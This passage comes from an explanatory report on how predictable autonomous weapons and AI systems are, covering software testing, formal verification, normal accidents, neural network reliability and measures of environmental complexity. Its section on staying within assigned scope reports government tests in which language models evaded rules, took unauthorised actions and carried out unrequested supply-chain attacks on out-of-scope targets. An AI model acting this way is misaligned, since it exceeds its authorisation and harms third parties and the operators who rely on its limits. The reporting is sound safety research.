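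The survey's most relevant case for autonomous systems is probably the Remote Agent, software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Testing pairs found over 80% of two kinds of flaw in its planner, but only about half of the flaws in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software whose failures depend on the order of events, and much of a weapon's software is of this kind.

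Testers still have to choose which values to try. They usually divide a continuous quantity such as longitude into a few ranges and assume that the software treats all values in a range the same way. A tester who put all longitudes in one range could cover every set of six conditions on an F-22 without testing whether the software works when the aircraft crosses the date line.

### Proving software correct

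A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody tests. Suppose that a weapon's program can send the firing command from only one place, and the instruction there is "fire if armed and target confirmed". Without running any of the 1.1 trillion combinations of conditions, an engineer can conclude that the program never sends the command while it registers the weapon as unarmed, whatever the other 38 conditions are.

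Proofs of whole programs follow the same principle but are far longer, and computers check the steps. In 2009 a team in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer) of fewer than 10,000 lines. So it is possible to verify how software of that size behaves in all conditions, at least for the properties that the proof covers.

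The proof shows that the program meets a written specification, but this helps an operator only if several other conditions hold. The computer and any translation of the code must behave as the proof assumes. "Armed" must mean that the weapon is armed, which it won't if a sensor is stuck. "Target confirmed" is harder to guarantee because it depends on recognising something in the outside world, and nobody has a precise definition of what a tank looks like to a camera. This is one reason neural networks, which learn from examples, are harder to verify. The specification must also describe what people want, and the patrol drone in Scharre's crisis example could satisfy its specification completely and still not do what people want.

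Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* adds that formal methods are tractable only if engineers design the system with them in mind, and that reliability can be calculated only if the number of interacting components stays low. Proof therefore weakens the claim that sophisticated software must be unpredictable, but it doesn't let designers add complexity freely. Designers who want proof have reason to write programs with few connections between their parts, or to pair a larger unproven program with a small proven safeguard.

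### Normal accidents

A weapon also includes radars, motors, radio links and a crew, and failures in these can combine in ways that no analysis of the software would reveal. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems of this sort are bound to have serious accidents. His argument has five steps:

1. Small things go wrong all the time in any large system. Seals leak, and people forget to open valves.
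2. Some systems have *interactive complexity*. Their parts affect each other outside the planned sequence of operation, so small failures can combine into something that nobody foresaw and that the operators can't understand as it happens.
3. Some systems also have *tight coupling*. There is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can stop it.
4. Designers can't list all the possible interactions in advance, so they can't remove them all.
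5. A system with both properties will therefore have a serious accident eventually, even if everyone involved is competent and careful.

"Normal" here means that the accidents result from the way the system is built. They may still be very rare.

Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

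About five minor faults had to coincide, and combination testing can handle that many conditions in software. But a plant with a thousand parts has roughly eight trillion sets of five, and nobody can test them all on a working reactor. Perrow's fourth step is strongest for physical systems of this kind.

The main reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s. The researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, all of which do complicated and dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credited this to how people worked. Crews train constantly and report small mistakes before they grow, several people check the same thing, and in an emergency the person who knows the problem best can take charge regardless of rank. On this view, a system's structure makes accidents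 possible, but how often they happen depends largely on the organisation that runs it.

The two positions are largely compatible. Perrow's conclusion gives no date or rate for accidents, so decades without one wouldn't refute it. This also makes it less useful to a commander, who needs to know whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. Scharre, who accepts the theory, agrees that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. But the organisations in the Berkeley studies could practise the same operations every day and learn from near misses. An army that uses a new weapon in battle for the first time has no such experience, and peacetime exercises may not provide it.

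UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and predicts that at least some will be both complex and tightly coupled. This is plausible for a network of air defences that share data and fire within seconds, but less so for a single missile with one seeker and one target. Such a missile might fail badly, but it has fewer parts to interact and its failure can't spread to other weapons. The theory is a reason to examine how a weapon is connected, but autonomy alone doesn't make a machine liable to normal accidents.

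### Weapons testing in 2025 and 2026

Weapons programmes usually run out of trials long before they reach these theoretical limits. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether American weapons work in realistic conditions, published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported that tests of Dark Eagle, the Army's hypersonic missile, had not produced enough data to judge whether it is effective. The office expected to have enough data after testing ended in March 2027, although the Army had planned to field the missile in 2026.

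Citing the same assessment, FlightGlobal reports that one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a longer-range anti-radar missile derived from the HARM, succeeded. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The missile's range and capabilities also exceed what most test facilities can accommodate, so its greater capability has made its performance harder to predict.

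Software is also part of the problem. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related* reports findings from the previous year that a Navy radar jammer's remaining reliability problems were in its software, and that testers could not draw definitive conclusions about the jammer's effectiveness.

*GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found four practices missing from the Pentagon's testing policies: early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing, regular feedback from users, and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of specific systems. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Digital twins could provide the thousands of trials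 that live firing can't, provided that they reproduce the real machine's errors. For example, a twin of the F-22 with its own, correct navigation code would not have revealed the fault that occurred when the real aircraft crossed the date line.

Some programmes are also starting production before they finish testing. The Air Force chose to start producing a new radar for the B-52 bomber with "very little development flight testing completed", according to the auditors' 2026 assessment, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026).

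Meanwhile, the test office has shrunk. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports auditors' findings that the Pentagon cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30, then raised them to 45, and that the number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but critics quoted in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) expect costly mistakes. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the public links to 25 years of its annual reports, which POGO, a watchdog group, has since archived on its website.

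## Systems that learn their behaviour from data

When the F-22's navigation failed at the date line, engineers could search its code for the mistake because people had written it. Engineers have much less to search in a trained neural network. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers that a computer has fitted to examples, and someone can read every number without learning what the network will do with a new input.

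### Rules and fitted numbers

Suppose an army wants software that tells tanks from trucks in photographs. A programmer could write a rule such as "if it has tracks and a turret, call it a tank", but would then have to define tracks and turrets in terms of pixels, and mud or branches may hide both. With a neural network, engineers don't write the rule at all:

1. They collect photographs and label each one "tank" or "truck".
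2. They set up layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. The first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last produces a score for each label.
3. They start with random weights, so the first scores are meaningless.
4. A computer runs a labelled photograph through the network, calculates how wrong the scores are, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong.
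5. It repeats this, often millions of times, until the network labels most of the photographs correctly.

The engineers then usually freeze the weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate its output for a particular photograph, but no single weight represents a turret, and each one slightly affects how the network handles many different pictures. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million weights, and someone who read them all would still have to run the network to find out how it labels a new picture. Researchers can partly trace what some units respond to, but this gives them much less than a readable rule.

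The examples also take the place of a written specification. If all the tanks in the photographs stood among trees, the network could label them correctly by recognising trees. Test photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem.

Repairs to a network are also less predictable than repairs to hand-written code, where a programmer can correct the one faulty line. Engineers who find a fault usually add examples of it to the training data and retrain the network, which changes weights that also affect its output for other pictures.

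### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed early on how strange a learned rule can be. They used one network that classifies handwritten digits and another, AlexNet, that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A program altered images at random and kept the versions that received the highest confidence scores for each category, whether or not they resembled anything.

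Within 50 generations, the digit network assigned at least 99.99% confidence to images that looked like static. AlexNet was harder to fool with such images. Its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 categories reached 99%. Images built from regular patterns fooled AlexNet much more effectively, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence in real photographs. Many contained a fragment of the real object, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball" image. Features like this were enough to separate baseballs from the other 999 categories, so the network could do well in training without learning what a whole baseball looks like.

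The researchers then added the fooling images to the digit network's training data as a separate class and retrained it. The network learned to recognise those images, but the program found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. Some images produced with one network also fooled others, including networks with a different structure. Copies of one weapon share its defects, as the F-22s did. The fooling images suggest that weapons of different types could also fail together if their networks learned from similar data.

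The study used a version of AlexNet, now obsolete, whose first choice of label was right for only 57% of ordinary test photographs. Modern classifiers do far better. Engineers can also train networks to resist small alterations, and can sometimes prove that they do. A specially bred image is unlikely to appear in front of a camera by accident, though an enemy could make one on purpose. The study matters to operators mainly because it shows that a network can give a high confidence score to something unlike anything in its training data, so they cannot rely on the score alone to warn them that an input is unfamiliar.

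### Proving what a network will do

Verifying a network means proving that every input in a chosen region gives an acceptable output. For example, the region might contain every picture that can be made by changing each brightness value in a photograph of a stop sign by at most two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The output is acceptable if "stop sign" still gets the highest score. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. With five possibilities for each, the number of pictures in the region has over 2,000 digits, which is too many to test.

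A proof can cover infinitely many inputs by dividing them into a finite number of cases, as a very small network shows. The network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. We want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums shows only that the sum is at most 2. But if we split the input range at zero, one unit always outputs 0 in each half, so the sum is at most 1 for every input.

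The best verification programs calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually establish whether most units are on or off without splitting, but no known method avoids this growth for every network. Researchers can build networks that encode a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. A method that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. Computer scientists have looked for a fast general solution for decades, and most doubt that one exists.

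Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the tools have come. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks varied greatly in size, and so did the properties:

| Network | Weights | Property to check |
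|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable within a set region |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | About 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice it gives |
| Indoor object recogniser | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one and all of 150,528 pixel values |

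The right-hand column matters more to an operator than the size of the network. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so people can describe whole classes of encounters between aircraft and check every case. One set of problems covers every state within the bounds of a simulated control task, where two to six variables describe each state. A proof like that can establish a real operating envelope. The possible images from a camera can't be described so simply, so the tools check only small changes to particular photographs. A proof that the label stays the same when the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre doesn't show whether it would stay the same in rain.

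The competitors voted on which problems to include in the main track, and some of the people who proposed problems had removed the easy ones, so the 94% does not estimate the share of weapons that engineers could verify. The verification tools also have faults. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample, though the winner did so only once.

One group of problems includes networks of different widths. On small photographs in ten categories, a standard network labelled 83.5% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct after changes of up to two brightness steps. A wider network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3%. The wider network was harder to prove things about but not necessarily more fragile, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its pictures, compared with 6.6% for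 the standard network, and many of those may have been safe. On another set of photographs, the wider network was slightly more accurate, and the verifier could also prove slightly more of its labels would stay correct.

### Are larger models less predictable?

Most evidence on how a system's size affects its predictability comes from language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. Developers release families of similar models in different sizes, and researchers can ask each model thousands of questions cheaply.

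*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, made by OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, with 15 phrasings of the request in each area. The paper estimated how difficult people would find each question and counted refusals and other non-answers separately from wrong answers.

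Larger models that were also trained to follow instructions answered more questions correctly, and their answers depended less on how the questions were worded. But users still had to check the answers, even to easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones, apart from near-perfect results on easy science questions. None of Meta's models reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions. The later models also avoided fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. People checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

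The researchers give addition as an example. Early models failed at simple sums, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers but might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =". Users of the later models get many more correct answers but have less idea when to expect a wrong one.

The newer models did succeed more often, so "reliable" in the title means predictable. The study is better evidence that size alone did not produce a safe region than that current models lack one, because all the models in it are now several generations old.

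However, the same study found that the difficulty of a question for people was strongly correlated with whether the models answered it correctly, except in one model family's attempts at addition. A forecaster who knows how hard a task is can therefore predict success considerably more accurately than one who relies on the average success rate. This supports training a separate model to forecast success from past results, although it could still fail to predict when a system will get an easy sum wrong for no obvious reason.

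### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Someone who finds a mistake also needs to know whether the model would make it again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by generally giving models the same task at least 30 times. They divided the error into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

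Their measure of *incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose we score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and measure error as the squared distance from 1. If a model answers a question correctly on a fraction p of attempts, its average error is 1 − p. Of this, (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. Two models can then make equally many mistakes in very different ways:

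| Average over ten questions | Right on 90% of attempts at every question | Always right on nine questions, always wrong on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Incoherence | 90% | 0% |

The first model is like System A, the drone that failed at random, and the second is like System B, which always failed in fog.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and programming. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder tasks take longer, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the success rates were similar.

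The effect of size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model makes fewer inconsistent mistakes, if its systematic mistakes decline faster. For example, if bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.07 while incoherence rises from 50% to 71%. The larger models followed this pattern on the hardest questions, where they made fewer mistakes overall.

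*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a related effect within single answers. Larger models began with better knowledge but deteriorated more as the answer went on. The inconsistent part of the error grew from 31% of the total in the smallest model to 49% in the largest, and the paper finds that the models' own uncertainty is not a guide to this part of the error. The paper is a preprint by one author, and those percentages come from models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights, so it is weak evidence about the largest systems.

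Averaging several attempts reduces inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from one OpenAI model, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but the bias stayed the same. A weapon could combine several readings of a target before firing, although nearly identical camera frames would probably share their errors. It can't average its shots in the same way, because each shot is irreversible.

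Newer or stronger models can also be more consistent than weaker ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed on ten closely related versions of an instruction. On one type of instruction, a word limit, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the ordinary measure and 88.0% on the strict one, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. If GPT-5 had failed independently on 4% of versions, it would have passed all ten only about 66% of the time, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular instructions. This makes them easier to learn and avoid.

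High accuracy doesn't guarantee this consistency, though. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several models were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run, so judging them by a single good run would have ranked them among the best.

Larger models usually fail less often than smaller ones, and some are much more consistent, so these studies don't support a general rule that larger models are less predictable. There is stronger evidence that behaviour is less predictable on long tasks, because errors become less repeatable as tasks get longer, even when the model stays the same.

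### Reliability over longer tasks

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, summarises performance on long tasks with *time horizons*. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

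A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than the tasks it completes reliably. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and the same chance of ruining the task with a mistake in each minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/8). To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to be limited to tasks of about 2.6 hours, and to succeed 99% of the time, to tasks of about seven minutes. An operator who took the eight-hour horizon to mean that the model could work reliably for eight hours would be badly mistaken, because it would fail half of its eight-hour tasks.

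In METR's early results from 2025, the 80% horizon was around a fifth of the 50% horizon. It would have been about a third if the risk of failure per minute were constant, so the AI systems failed more of the short tasks than this simple model implies. Task length is still useful for forecasting success, but the operator also needs to know the kind of task. Horizons have grown quickly since those results, so systems can now complete longer tasks, but they still fail about half of the tasks at their 50% horizon.

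### Staying within the assigned scope

A model can also complete its task and still do something the operator had ruled out. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checks for this in hacking tests where models must find hidden text on simulated computers, within limits on what they may attack and how. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, all five models in one set of tests tried to get around the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and two Anthropic models in 9.1% and 7.8%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance alone could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, so the figures show no clear change from one version to the next.

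In a separate exercise, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes two of these to Sol, and notes that the institute gave the models live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. The actions were still failures, because the institute intended the models to attack only the simulated networks. But incomplete instructions may have partly caused them, and an operator can correct instructions more easily than a model's weights.

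On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published the results of a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that is newer and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this gap may reflect skill, since a weaker model could attempt such an attack and fail. However, greater skill also makes the same tendency more dangerous for an operator.

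OpenAI's own results, however, favour Astra, which the company describes as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security company Socket, quotes the figures and criticises the launch announcement for omitting less favourable findings by independent testers. OpenAI did include those findings in its technical documentation.

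| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI: completed an attack outside its scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of figures can be correct, because the test conditions differed, just as the weather differed when System B moved to a foggier base. Even the ranking of the two models is reversed between the two tests. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to stay within its limits in the British simulation too.

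These failures have features of both systematic and inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Attacking an unauthorised target requires a series of steps that fit together, so the failure is not simply incoherent. But Astra completed such an attack in fewer than a third of the runs, so an operator who knew about the tendency still couldn't predict which runs would go wrong.

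OpenAI later found a similar problem. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A newer version had not solved the problem, though this time the company found it before the public release.

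### From language models to weapons and vehicles

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. This is a good reason not to assume that the results for language models hold for weapons in general. A missile's image recogniser, a drone's flight controller and a program that writes briefings may all contain neural networks, but they do different jobs and fail in different ways.

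All neural networks have weights that are hard to interpret, and all are subject to the same basic limits of verification, but the practical consequences depend partly on how many inputs a network has. A small flight controller may have so few that engineers can prove useful properties that hold in every state it is likely to meet. An image recogniser in a weapon or a driverless car has thousands of inputs, and a proof about one photograph does not establish how it will perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

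The results on inconsistency need careful interpretation because language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. An image recogniser with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same picture. But two pictures of one vehicle, taken a moment apart, always differ slightly. If those differences change the label, the operator sees inconsistent behaviour even though the calculation contains no randomness.

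Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. An autopilot measures the aircraft's position many times a second and corrects small errors as they appear, so a three-hour flight need not resemble three hours of programming, and a time horizon should not be read as a flight time. The comparison is closer for a machine that has to plan a search, interpret what it finds and decide what to do next, because an early misunderstanding can affect every later decision.

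Language models already have a more direct role in military decision support. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite images, radar and other information. According to Palantir, users can ask it questions and request recommendations in plain English. The findings that language models can give plausible wrong answers and are sensitive to wording are relevant to such a system, even if a person makes the final decision.

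The tests of scope apply best to machines that can choose their own intermediate steps. A missile that only compares images with a list of targets can strike the wrong object, but it cannot break into a supplier's computer to complete its mission. A language model allowed to plan the mission and operate other software would have many more ways to complete it, including some the commander had forbidden.

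## Complexity of the operating environment

The HARM and the Harpy show that the same targeting algorithm is harder to predict when it is exposed to more of the world. But an environment can be simple in one respect and complex in another, so it helps to assess each aspect of its complexity separately.

### Six parts of an environment

The first part is the number and variety of objects. The second is clutter, meaning whatever blocks the machine's view or its path. The others are how fast things change, how much of what matters the sensors can observe, whether civilians are present, and whether an opponent is adapting to the machine. This is a rough comparison of four settings for a drone that looks for enemy ships or vehicles:

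| | Open sea | Desert | City street | Jammed front line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Few, mostly ships | Few | Very many, of many kinds | Many, including wrecks and debris |
| Clutter | Low, apart from waves | Low to moderate | High | High: trees, ruins and smoke |
| Rate of change | Slow, apart from weather | Slow, apart from dust storms | Fast, from second to second | Fast, and both sides keep bringing in new equipment |
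| What sensors can observe | A long way, except in fog | A long way, except in dust | Short distances between buildings | Only part of the scene, because of camouflage and jamming |
| Civilians | Merchant and fishing crews | Few | Very many | Usually few, though some stay |
| Adapting opponent | In wartime | In wartime | In wartime | Always |

The table doesn't rank the environments overall because the front line is worse for a drone that depends on a radio link, while the street is worse for a weapon that must not hit civilians.

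An opponent can be formidable even when the rest of the environment is simple. Joseph Sifakis's *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* compares the environments of several machines, including a chess robot, a football-playing robot and a driverless car. The chess robot has an opponent, but it can see the whole board and identify every piece with certainty. The football robot has to work out the positions and speeds of the players and the ball from moving images. Even the number of vehicles around the driverless car changes unpredictably, and the traffic rules are hard to formalise.

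The parts affect each other, since clutter also limits what a sensor can observe, but they still help explain why some weapons worry people less than others. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) note in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that older air defences have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons. They give three reasons: these defences cover a fixed area, their operators are beside them, and they look for simple targets such as incoming projectiles. The first two reasons concern where the weapon works and who is there, and have little to do with how sophisticated its software is.

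### A score for mazes

Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich, two researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah, tried to put a number on the complexity of a robot's surroundings. Their robots had to find their way through mazes to a goal. Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, explains how the score works:

1. *Branching* measures how many ways the robot could go. If there are A possible directions at some point, the branching there is (A − 2)/2. This gives 0 in a corridor, 0.5 at a T-junction and 1 at a crossroads. The computer averages this over roughly the last 20 metres of travel and gives more weight to nearby points.
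2. *Clutter* combines how often the robot changes direction, how much its speed varies, and how much its sonar readings change.
3. The complexity of the world is branching + 0.71 × clutter, with a maximum of 1. The factor of 0.71 gives the two parts equal influence on average.

Crandall and Goodrich's *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* gives two example mazes with average complexity scores of 0.373 and 0.216. The first also looks more complex to a person, which is some evidence that the score measures complexity.

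They then tested how complexity affects performance. Forty volunteers controlled simulated robots in a total of 120 ten-minute sessions. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and others placed a series of markers on a map for it to follow. Performance was the robot's speed towards its goal as a fraction of the highest possible speed. With the joystick, the best average performance was between 0.5 and 0.6 at a complexity of 0.2, and about 0.4 at 0.7. Greater complexity also generally reduced performance with the other two methods. It tended to shorten the robot's neglect time, which is how long the robot could work unattended before its expected performance became unacceptable.

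Crandall discusses problems with the score. In the middle of the scale, performance levelled off and sometimes rose slightly as the score increased. Clutter alone matched performance more closely than the combined score did. He kept branching in the formula because junctions generally make navigation harder, but concluded that a weighted sum was imperfect. For example, a maze with a branching score of 0.35 and no clutter gets the same total as one with no branching and a clutter score of 0.49, although one may be much harder for a robot to navigate.

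The computer also calculates the score from the robot's own movements and sonar readings, so a robot that swerves a lot makes its surroundings look more cluttered. Crandall found that this made little difference in practice. A bigger problem is that the operator has to decide whether to send the robot into a place before it has driven through and produced a score.

Crandall and Goodrich also warn that complexity depends on the task and the robot's abilities, so the same world can be very complex for one robot and quite simple for another. In their experiment, for example, a robot that needed an instruction at every junction had more trouble in a maze with many junctions. Crandall found that branching had little or no effect on robots that followed markers on a map, at least while someone was attending to them.

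The difficulty of an outdoor environment also depends on how a drone navigates. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), some drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. A drone that relied only on this method would get lost over the open sea, the simplest-looking setting in the table above, because there are no roads or rivers to compare. A drone with a working satellite receiver would have no difficulty there.

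### The ALFUS framework

A more ambitious attempt came from a NIST-sponsored working group of American government laboratories, military users and contractors. Its framework, set out in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), describes an uncrewed vehicle by the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people. The group argued that independence alone is not enough to measure autonomy, since a washing machine needs no help during a wash but few people would call it highly autonomous.

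The central idea for the environment is the *solution ratio*:

solution ratio = number of possible choices ÷ number of choices that achieve the task

A robot that can drive in any direction across a flat, empty field has a ratio of 1. If it comes to a fork where only one of four tracks leads to its destination, the ratio is 4. If none of its possible actions would work, the ratio is infinite.

The ratio depends on the task as well as the place. For a vehicle crossing a flat desert, the ratio may be 1 for nearly the whole trip. But if a weapon has to hit one particular truck among 50 similar ones parked in that desert, the ratio is 50.

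Huang and colleagues recognised that the ratio does not measure how hard the correct choice is to carry out. A railway and a tunnel through rubble each offer only one way forward, so both have a ratio of 1, but the tunnel is much harder to get through. They therefore added levels of difficulty, from open ground to a bridge narrower than the vehicle. They also wanted to measure how fast conditions change, whether the changes follow a pattern, and how many features of the surroundings the machine can recognise.

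The list of environmental factors covers most of the parts in the table of four settings. It includes weather, terrain, obstacles, traffic, jamming, decoys and changes an enemy makes in response to the machine's actions. It has no separate category for civilians.

The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a measuring instrument. Huang and colleagues left the scale for the solution ratio "to be defined" and had no formulas for the individual factors. One difficulty was that the factors affect one another. Clay may be easy to drive on until heavy rain makes it almost impassable for a light vehicle, so separate scores for soil and weather would not capture this effect.

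Averaging scores can also hide a serious problem. Suppose we score six parts of an environment from 0 (easy) to 1 (impossible). Five get 0.1, but the sixth gets 1 because smoke blinds the machine's only camera. The average of 0.25 suggests a fairly easy environment, even though the machine can't do its job. Huang and colleagues noted that a minimum or maximum may sometimes be better than an average. They also left open whether to compare all machines on one scale or only within a particular context. Given Crandall and Goodrich's warning, a single scale for every machine and task seems unlikely to work.

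### Conditions that differ from training

For systems that learn from examples, it matters a great deal whether the environment resembles the one in the examples, and even a good measure of complexity would leave this out. A network trained only on pictures of city streets might do better in a city than in a nearly empty desert.

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the conditions for which engineers built or trained a system and the conditions it meets in use. "Distribution" here means which situations occur and how often. There are two main ways in which it can shift:

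- Familiar conditions become more or less common. This happened to System B, the drone that always fails in fog, when the army moved it to a foggier base.
- The system meets conditions that were not in its training or tests at all, such as a new kind of camouflage.

An operator who knows the success rate in each familiar condition can allow for the first kind by recalculating the average. This is impossible for the second kind, because nobody knows the success rate in the new condition. The recogniser may work well or fail every time. It may also report high confidence in a wrong answer, as the experiments with fooling images showed, so the operator might not notice that anything has changed.

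Armies are especially exposed to distribution shift. Kayser and Pletsch point out that a battlefield is less structured than most civilian settings and that opponents hide their equipment or design it to be hard to detect. They quote Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), as saying that training data for neural networks "needs to closely resemble operational conditions". Such data is difficult to collect before a war, when an army has few pictures showing how the enemy's vehicles will look after months of fighting.

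Figures from Ukraine suggest how much operating conditions affect performance. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a CSIS report on the use of AI in the war. According to CSIS, the range of automatic target recognition has grown from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in optimal conditions. Someone who had seen the technology only in optimal conditions would therefore expect about twice the range it normally achieves in combat. These figures come from a survey of systems in use, not from an experiment that changed one condition at a time, so they don't show how much of the loss is due to weather, camouflage or other factors.

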